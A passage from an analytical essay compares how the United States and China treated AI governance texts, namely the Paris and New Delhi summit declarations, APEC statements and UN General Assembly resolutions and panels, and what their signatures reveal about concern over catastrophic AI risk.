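That was much closer to the British objection. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", Unique Tokens reported. Ministers repeated the line almost word for word for months. Vallance (2025) used it in February in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, and Twycross (2025) used it in July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Both said Britain agreed with much of the text. Clark (2025), in another written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, added that Britain had sought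 wording that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to agree on every part.

Britain and the United States seem to have had opposite objections on governance. Britain wanted the text to be clearer about international governance, whereas the United States, if the unnamed official is right, wanted less of it. Britain probably had little trouble with the word "sustainable", since according to Clark it signed other agreements at the summit, covering sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

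There are reasons to doubt Britain's official explanation. According to Unique Tokens, one person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was too vague. *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that on the day, the minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". It also notes speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with Washington. University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* names two apparent motives, alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Before Britain refused, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of its AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did.

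Britain has at least given its reasons publicly and consistently, and the text of the statement supports them because it contains almost nothing about security. Britain may also have had other reasons.

### What China said and what the text offered it

Zhang Guoqing, Xi's envoy, told the summit on February 10 that China was willing to work with others to promote development, "safeguard security" and share what AI achieves, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He said China had always approached AI governance with a "highly responsible attitude" and promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He also called for AI for good, wider sharing of its benefits and better global governance, and invited the world's developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. In Xinhua's account, he did not mention any particular disaster or losing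 control of AI. Wu Zhaohui had been more specific at Bletchley, where he called for AI to remain under human control.

China's endorsement was largely consistent with its earlier positions, although *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that it surprised some observers. Beijing had asked for help for developing countries, a larger role for the UN and room for each country to follow its own path, and the statement includes all three. The emphasis on open models also suited Beijing, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model for free the month before. The statement also lists an event in Shanghai among its milestones. Most importantly, it has none of the thresholds, outside evaluations or exchanges of test data that were in the Seoul ministers' text. The phrase "human rights based" was perhaps the least comfortable part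 for Beijing, but it had accepted similar language at Bletchley.

Xinhua's reports give no official reason for China's signing, so this explains only why the text was easy to sign. Chinese state media did make use of the American refusal. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) contrasts Vance's attack on regulation with Emmanuel Macron's call for global rules. The China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) opens by claiming that the American absence had made Xi's initiative more relevant.

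The better evidence of Chinese interest in severe risks comes from outside the summit's main proceedings. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said at a side event in Paris organised by the Tony Blair Institute that cooperation on AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). According to the edited text of her speech, she also said that the first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio had led and published shortly before the summit, had received much attention in China. CSIS noted that China had announced a new body in answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though it worked differently from the American and British ones. Fu holds no government post that would let her commit Beijing, and the new body could have many purposes, but her remarks and the body both have more to do with catastrophic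 risk than the statement China signed.

### The complaint that Paris dropped safety

Many people who had welcomed Bletchley thought the statement was a retreat. Bradley told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a "wasted opportunity". CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Criticism also came from people whose main concern wasn't extinction. In Computer Weekly's article *AI Action Summit*, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and offered no tools for holding companies to account.

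Ó hÉigeartaigh complained about the event itself. He wrote that organisations that wanted to present work on security threats had to do so in hotels around the city, and that discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room.

The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on the draft. The nearest to a direct answer came from Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron and had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", saying there was "no evidence" for them. That was too strong even then, since researchers had published experiments in which models deceived people, and Bengio's report, written with more than a hundred contributors, had just come out. Macron was milder. He said in his closing speech that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust. Down To Earth's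 *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* explains that the organisers had also put safety under a broader theme called "Trust in AI", one of five at the summit.

Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, offered a more practical defence of the summit. He told Computer Weekly that institutions and money mattered far more than a communiqué, and pointed to the new public interest AI foundation and the coalition on sustainability. That is a fair defence, but neither project was set up to deal with the frontier risks that critics raised.

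### Why neither choice settles the question of catastrophic risk

A government deeply worried about an AI catastrophe could have signed the Paris statement, and so could one that gives it no thought. The worried government might value the sentence commending Bletchley, or just want to keep the summits going, and the indifferent one would find nothing in the text to trouble it. Either could also have refused, the worried government because the text was too weak and the indifferent one because it disliked the UN or the word "sustainable". If both kinds of government were about equally likely to sign, a signature is almost no evidence of whether a government is worried.

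France signed the Paris statement, although the head of its own summit thought catastrophic risks were fiction. Britain refused, although its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", in a remark that Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes. It would be a mistake to infer from these choices that France was more concerned about catastrophe than Britain, and just as mistaken to infer from China's signature that it was more concerned than the United States.

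### What Vance's speech adds

The speech is better evidence than the refusal because Vance talked about safety in it, on behalf of the administration. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that conferences like this one were often "too risk averse" and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. When large incumbents ask for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbents. Fifteen months earlier, Kamala Harris had warned of AI-made bioweapons. Unique Tokens reported that Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called the change a "180-degree turnaround".

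Vance did acknowledge that AI could be dangerous. He compared it to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held in Paris the day before, saying such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. He promised to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

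Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris, argued in *Emergency blog post* that that last line was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement of safety than anything in the leaked statement. This is reasonable, given how little the statement says. He also thought Vance might accept light regulation aimed only at the most extreme risks, because those were the ones Vance had not played down. This argument is weaker because it relies on what Vance left out. He never mentioned biological weapons, loss of control or an accident with a powerful model, and the threats he did describe came from hostile governments using AI for spying, military intelligence, propaganda and censorship. His speech is good evidence that in February 2025 the administration ranked safety well below growth and competition with China, but much weaker evidence that it thought a catastrophe impossible,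 since Vance did not say so.

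## Why did both sign in New Delhi and at APEC?

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, the first time since Bletchley that both had backed the main text of an AI summit. Nine months later, in Shenzhen, they joined the other members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in adopting two more texts that deal partly with AI. All three texts are mostly about growth, skills and access to technology, so the two governments may have agreed only because they were promising so little.

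### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

The declaration, which Bhavsar (2026) reprinted in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, has a preamble, seven short sections and a conclusion. The sections, which the hosts called pillars or chakras, cover access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems. In most of them, the governments agree on something broad, for instance that scientists need better AI infrastructure, and then "take note of" a charter, platform or set of principles connected with the summit. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a document conventionally means neither approving nor disapproving of it, so a government could endorse the declaration without joining any of these projects.

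The drafters use "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times in fewer than a thousand words. They mention sovereignty only once, but in a prominent place, where the governments promise to work towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". This is about the closest they come to a general promise, and it has no deadline or budget.

The section on secure and trusted AI is three sentences long. The governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI the basis for building trust. They say it remains important to understand "potential security aspects", but do not explain what those are. They also recognise the value of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation, and mention the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. A laboratory could use the collection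 to test a dangerous model, but is not required to. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

The declaration doesn't mention ethical safeguards or transparency, though Fortune listed both among its ambitions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told the magazine that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security risks "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. AI companies made separate voluntary promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test the systems in more languages, but neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities.

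### Why it came out a day late

India had been expected to publish the declaration on Friday, February 20, but released it late on Saturday. The wording was probably already settled by then. On the Friday, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that his team was only trying to maximise the number of endorsers, which he hoped would pass 80, according to Common Dreams. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated to member states on February 10, supports his account. It matches the final text almost word for word, with a blank for the number of countries, so any government holding out that week won no real change in the text.

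The United States and China were both on the first list of 88 endorsers. Common Dreams had reported on the Friday that the United States would apparently not endorse, which was a reasonable guess after what the American delegation had said that day. The total later rose to 91, which Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a strengthening consensus, but neither power was among the additions. The Pioneer also found Iran, Myanmar and Ukraine on the list. A statement that all of these governments could accept was unlikely to require much of any of them.

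### What the American delegation said

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, led the American delegation, which the White House said also included senior State and Commerce officials. He spoke on the Friday, before the declaration came out. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) took its headline from his bluntest line. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments that AI governance had to be local and advised them against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Within about a day, his own government endorsed the declaration, which is itself fairly close to purely symbolic.

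Kratsios also criticized the focus on risk more harshly than Vance had in Paris. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and said that building policy around "safety and speculative risks" protected dominant companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". At Bletchley, Gina Raimondo had cited the nuclear age as an example of rival superpowers learning to reassure each other. Kratsios drew the opposite lesson, describing nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world had abandoned.

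Kratsios never said which risks he considered speculative, so his speech doesn't show that the administration had ruled out a catastrophe. But Vance had said that some safety concerns would still matter, and Kratsios offered no such reassurance about severe risks. His examples of how to win the public's trust were protecting children, preventing censorship and respecting intellectual property.

### What Washington could accept a year after Paris

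The same administration had refused the Paris statement, which was also non-binding and mostly about access and development. Comparing the two texts gives a fairly good idea of why it signed one and refused the other.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Coordinated governance, with two planned UN bodies and credit to the UN, EU and G7 | International cooperation that respects national sovereignty; no mention of the UN or of governance |
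| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Affordable access and skills for "all sections of society"; no mention of inclusiveness, gender or diversity |
| Sustainability | AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"; the UN's development goals | Energy-efficient systems; no mention of sustainability, climate or the environment |
| Risk | Continued work on risks to information integrity; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | Unspecified "security aspects"; no mention of earlier summits |

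The New Delhi statement omits nearly everything that officials and reporters had named as an American objection in Paris, though it covers most of the same subjects. The governments acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, for example, but they emphasize efficiency, which any business wants, rather than sustainability. This supports the view that Washington disliked the multilateral language in Paris, and probably the references to inclusion and sustainability too. The clause on information integrity, which Vance would have read as an invitation to censorship, is also gone.

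Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on the legal form. Its *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even from an administration that rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That may be true, but it can't explain the change since Paris, because the Paris statement wasn't binding either. Brookings also notes that Kratsios accepted the need for regulatory frameworks, but he was talking about American law, so his remark is weak evidence of what Washington would accept abroad.

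Washington also had commercial reasons to sign. Kratsios used the speech to promote a programme for exporting American AI, with new financing for poorer buyers and a volunteer corps to help them install it. A declaration about giving every country affordable access to AI fits that export effort. Relations with the host were also improving. Fortune reported that, on the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China's AI efforts. Refusing India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward, though no American official has publicly given that as a reason for signing.

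### China's endorsement from a distance

China endorsed the declaration although few Chinese people seem to have been there. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant as saying that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent", and explains that the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. This is one person's impression, and it seems to cover companies and researchers as well as officials. The low attendance is poor evidence of a snub, because a government that wanted to snub India could have declined to endorse the declaration.

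The text explains China's endorsement about as well as it explains America's. It includes help for countries that lack AI resources, favorable mention of open-source applications and respect for national sovereignty, all of which Beijing had been asking for since Bletchley. It omits the Seoul ministers' plans for risk thresholds and shared testing data. Beijing signed even though it didn't get a role for the United Nations, which is further evidence that its preference for the UN did not keep it out of the Seoul statement.

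### The safety report that only China backed

The two governments differed over another document that same month. In early February, a team led by Yoshua Bengio published *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio lists China among the nominators. The United States had backed the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

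Unlike the New Delhi Declaration, the report is entirely about severe risks. It found that the evidence for several of them had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but still not good enough. It also discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take certain precautions if a model proves to have certain capabilities. These ideas are close to the plans in the Seoul ministerial statement, which the United States endorsed and China did not. The two governments had therefore roughly swapped positions on this subject in under two years.

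China's support for the report was limited. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and the authors had full control over the content. By nominating a member, Beijing showed that it was willing to be associated with a scientific assessment of extreme risks, and it got an early look at the text. It did not accept the findings or promise to act on them, and the nomination was not a public statement by the Chinese government on the report's findings.

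The American refusal is equally hard to interpret. The news came from Bengio rather than from an American explanation, and it is unclear whether Washington disliked the findings or was withdrawing from another international project, as it had from several others. Kratsios's remarks about speculative risks two weeks later fit the first explanation. But Brookings noted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, still convened an international network of safety institutes, which suggests the administration had some interest in dangerous models. Even so, the split over the report is better evidence of the two governments' positions on catastrophic risk than their signatures in New Delhi, because the report addressed that risk.

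### How APEC reaches agreement

APEC has no list of endorsers. Its members adopt texts by consensus, so a leaders' text is weak evidence of what the United States or China wanted, as at the United Nations. The members also describe APEC's principles as voluntary and non-binding, the same words India often used in New Delhi.

AI became a substantial part of the APEC leaders' texts in 2025, when they met in South Korea and adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) summarises it as a plan for using AI to raise productivity and growth. Its priorities include secure, accessible and reliable AI systems, preparing workers, and investment in infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China blocked the initiative, although they had split over the Paris statement that same year.

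China chaired APEC in 2026 and held a forum on AI in Chengdu that July. The forum's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026) encouraged AI development that "prioritizes security" and innovation that addresses risks, again without naming any risks. The Chinese version uses the word *anquan*, which means both security and safety, so a Chinese reader could take the phrase as "safety first". American officials, who had been avoiding the language of safety, could point to the word "security" in the English version.

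The rest of the Chengdu statement looks like a trade between the United States and China. It praises market-oriented policies and moving data across borders, both long-standing American causes. It also offers help for members with less AI capacity and support for open-source models, which China favours. The support for open-source models depends on developers using strong safeguards. That condition comes closer to a real safety measure than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, though members only "encourage" it.

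### How AI nearly vanished from the Shenzhen texts

Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, China proposed a statement specifically about AI. According to EconoTimes, APEC's account of November 16 described a Chinese text that would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and would call for safe and trusted development and action on digital divides. The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese official chairing the preparatory talks, said members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the leaders' joint text, and a senior official insisted that new tensions between Washington and Beijing would not derail it, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026).

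On November 19 the leaders adopted a different text, the *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies* (APEC, 2026), which is mainly about jobs. Like the Chinese proposal, it covers health care, education, energy and digital access, but it mentions AI only in the name of the 2025 initiative. Everywhere else it refers to "digital and emerging technologies", fourteen times in six paragraphs, including in clumsy phrases like "digital and emerging technologies literacy". It reads as if someone had replaced the word "AI" late in the drafting. The call for safe and trusted development is also missing, and the word "safety" appears only in a phrase about occupational safety and health.

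The leaders' main text has traces of the same change. The *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026) encourages members to address risks such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies" for malicious purposes. In place of that phrase, the Chinese version, published by 川观新闻 as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), and the Russian wording on Vesti.ru, a state broadcaster's website, both have "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". It is more likely that the two translators worked from an earlier draft that named AI than that they added the same words by accident.

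We can only guess who took the word out. China is the least likely candidate, because it had proposed a text on AI. The Trump administration, which prefers "super intelligence", may have resisted the usual term, but any of the other members could also have objected. Under consensus, one determined member can remove a word that the other twenty would have accepted. The host may well prefer a vaguer text to none, since Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) could then report that the leaders had adopted an outcome.

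Neither Shenzhen text names a severe harm. The phrase about malicious misuse could cover a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, but it comes right after data breaches and scams, and the leaders are clearly thinking about crime. The Outlook mentions biotechnology, one of the two main worries at Bletchley, only as a way to improve agriculture.

### Is access easier to agree on because it costs so little?

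Signing in New Delhi did not require either government to do anything differently. After Shenzhen, an APEC working group on human resources has to follow up on the employment statement, and officials must mention progress in an annual report. The Seoul ministers' statement, which included a plan for risk thresholds, called for more than the New Delhi or APEC texts, and China did not join it.

The texts' weak commitments can only partly explain the signatures, because the United States refused the Paris statement, which also required almost nothing of it. A text also has to avoid words that a government has been attacking at home, which India's drafters did and the French drafters did not.

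Both governments also stand to gain from wider access to AI. Kratsios told the summit that America was the only AI superpower "willing and able" to empower its partners. China makes a similar case for itself, offering open models and training. Each can endorse a sentence about spreading AI to poorer countries and then use it to promote its own products over the other's. They do agree on the goal of wider access, but they still compete over who supplies the technology.

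Neither government was necessarily indifferent to catastrophe. APEC is an economic forum, so its leaders were unlikely to settle the control of weapons in a text about jobs and trade. Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen that same month, but in their own meeting, where the nineteen other members could not veto the wording.

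## How have they treated civilian AI texts at the United Nations?

All 193 UN member states can take part in the General Assembly, whereas APEC is regional and the hosts of AI summits choose their guests. The Chinese delegation at Bletchley had asked for that kind of universal forum. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted by consensus four main texts on civilian AI, and the United States blocked none of them. In February 2026, the United States forced a vote on appointing a panel of scientists and lost 117 to 2. All of these texts exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles separately.

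### One American resolution and one Chinese

The Biden administration produced the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on March 21. On July 1 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to develop and use AI themselves. The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote.

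| Subject | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that serves the UN's development goals | Help for developing countries in building AI capacity |
| Risks | Bias, loss of privacy, threats to information integrity, wider digital divides, accidents, malicious actors | Unspecified "risks and challenges" from improper or malicious use; bias; risks of open models |
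| Testing | Evaluation before release and incident reporting afterwards | Only a mention in a definition |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights |
| Role of the UN | Helps reach a global consensus | An "important role" in capacity-building |

The American text comes closest to mentioning catastrophic risk at the end of a long list of harms, where it refers to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration less than five months earlier.

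American officials were blunter in their speeches. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the UN, said AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her next example was deepfakes in political debates, so she was probably using "existential" loosely. Harris was clearer, and largely repeated what she had said in London. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note, quotes her on "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" as well as bias. The administration evidently had such risks in mind, but either failed to get them into the text or did not try. It was negotiating with more than 120 countries, many of which cared more about access to the technology.

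### Why each backed the other's text

The United States and China each sponsored the other's draft, but neither was an original sponsor. The UN General Assembly's records list China among the countries that later joined the American draft's 55 original sponsors, and the United States among those that later joined the Chinese draft's 28. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined the American text at the last minute, and China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) calls the United States a "last-minute addition" to the Chinese one.

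The United States got its vocabulary into general use. China's July resolution reaffirms the American one in its preamble and repeats the American description of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including the words about full respect for human rights. American diplomats could present it as a follow-up to their own resolution.

The July resolution let China lead on a subject that most developing countries care about, and gave it a line it could use against American policy. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The day it passed, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American restrictions did not fit that principle, and attacked a proposed Treasury rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI and chips, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also thanked the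 United States for its positive role in the process.

The United States co-sponsored the July text even though it could expect to hear this sentence quoted against it. Almost the same words were in the American draft of March 11, in a paragraph on the private sector and fair competition, and the United States could hardly object in July to a phrase it had asked the whole Assembly to accept in March. The phrase also names no country, so an American official could just as well quote it against Chinese subsidies.

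China got less of what it wanted on the UN's authority. Fu said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, ABC News reported, but the resolution uses "central" to describe the UN's role in development cooperation, which hardly anyone disputes.

The two governments gave up little by supporting each other's texts. According to the legal note, the March resolution set no rules and started no process towards a treaty, and Bloomberg described the July one as largely symbolic. In May, between the two resolutions, China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which included plans for risk thresholds and shared testing data. Neither UN resolution contains comparable plans, although the American one encourages testing in general terms.

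### The Global Digital Compact and the bodies it promised

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a general agreement on digital technology. One of its five objectives deals with AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described that part as the first truly universal agreement on governing AI internationally. Gill (2024) also noted in *Global Digital Compact* that the adoption was unanimous, so the United States and China both accepted it.

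The Compact says that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This is a broader warning than any in the two resolutions, though it covers all emerging technologies and names no disaster. The Compact gives the UN an "important role" in shaping, enabling and supporting AI governance. In it, governments also promise to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the Paris statement later reaffirmed.

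Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over how the bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on August 26. It gives the panel 40 members, with no more than two from any one country, who serve as individuals for three years. They review existing research and publish one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may inform governments but not tell them what to do. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. Its co-chairs write a summary. After the second meeting, in 2027, governments will review the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

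Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself. The delegate stressed sovereignty, fairness and help for poorer countries, and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That account mentions no American comment on the AI text.

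That morning, the American delegation demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same on AI. The administration already had a policy basis for objecting, since its AI Action Plan, published in July, criticised international governance efforts. Officials may have thought the bodies too weak to bother with, or nobody in Washington may have been paying attention. Either way, it would be a mistake to count this adoption as American support.

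### "We totally reject"

Four weeks later, on September 24, Michael Kratsios said at a Security Council debate on AI that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. The next day the UN launched the Global Dialogue, and the United States stayed away, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

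Kratsios also attacked concern about the risks themselves. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". This is the most direct dismissal of catastrophic risk by either government at the UN. However, by using the word "fixation" he was criticizing how much other people talk about the risk, and he could think the danger is exaggerated without thinking it is zero.

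Ma Zhaoxu, China's vice foreign minister, told the Council that countries should develop AI norms by international consensus. He condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS took as a reference to American export controls. China also warned against limiting AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. Much of this was about who should have the technology and who should write the rules, and only loosely about its risks.

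The United States endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration five months after Kratsios's speech, so CSIS went too far in reading the speech as a sign of scepticism even of voluntary compacts. But the administration repeated its objection to the UN in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

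### The vote on the panel

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 scientists and other experts for the panel, and the General Assembly only had to appoint them. On February 12, 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China voted yes, as did America's European and Asian allies. Seventy-two member states did not vote.

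The American delegate began by raising sovereignty, and objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United Nations account of her remarks includes nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

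Her complaint described the panel poorly. The panel may not prescribe policy, so it cannot regulate anything, and its members cannot even compel a company to respond to them. Her phrase "as currently constituted" hints that she disliked the panel's membership or design, but she did not explain it. Chinese influence may have been part of the worry, because the AI Action Plan lists countering it in international bodies as a goal. The rules allow at most two Chinese members out of 40, which limits the influence China could have through the panel itself.

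The American argument would be fairer if it were about where the panel might lead. A UN advisory group proposed the panel and wanted its scientific assessments, like those for climate change, to inform a policy dialogue working towards a multilateral framework. A government that doesn't want such a framework has a reason to oppose the panel too, even if the panel has no powers.

After the vote, China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and wanted its work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's vote publicly endorsed a body that would study AI's dangers, among other things, but its delegate chose to emphasise help for developing countries.

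### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The United States had voted against the panel and called the Dialogue an overreach, but it apparently decided that attending was better than staying away. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation at the working level.

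China's part is less clear. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN convened all 193 member states, but their account of the session covers the American and EU statements and no Chinese one. That week, at the AI for Good summit, a neighbouring UN event, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The invitation supports the view that China stayed out of the testing plans at Bletchley and Seoul because it objected to their partners and terms rather than to testing. But an institute's invitation is a much smaller step than letting foreign evaluators examine a Chinese model.

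The panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. It estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Judging by this report, the panel had not become the regulator the United States feared.

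During the preparations, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development is therefore typical of governments at the UN, and is weak evidence of how worried it is about AI compared with the others.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres had grown more alarmed about AI. In September 2026 he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats and warned that isolated, unverifiable pauses by developers would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight.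 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements could be a starting point.

The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation. He said this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

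There is no known official reply to the proposal from the United States or China, although both have permanent seats on the Council. Judging by its earlier statements, the United States would almost certainly object to independent oversight organised through the UN. Guterres has also proposed using the panel and the Dialogue to build the kind of framework that the American delegate seemed to fear in February, so her worry now looks better founded.

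The proposal would be awkward for Beijing too, because Guterres wants verification. So far, supporting the UN on AI has required only votes and speeches from China, since none of the texts it backed lets outsiders check a Chinese model. If China accepted UN verification after staying out of weaker arrangements at Bletchley and Seoul, that would be much stronger evidence of concern about severe risks than anything it has endorsed in the Assembly.

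### Is the American objection to the risks or to the UN?

The Trump administration's formal objections at the UN nearly all concern sovereignty, the UN's mandate and who should control AI policy. A government could hold those views and still take the dangers of AI very seriously, and the administration's domestic policy suggests that it takes some of them seriously. According to Tanner and colleagues, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that sets up a classified process for identifying certain frontier models and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order is voluntary, does not directly mention testing and focuses heavily on cybersecurity, so it does not prove that the administration is worried about an AI catastrophe. But a government that thought advanced models were harmless would have little reason to want early access to them for its security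 agencies.

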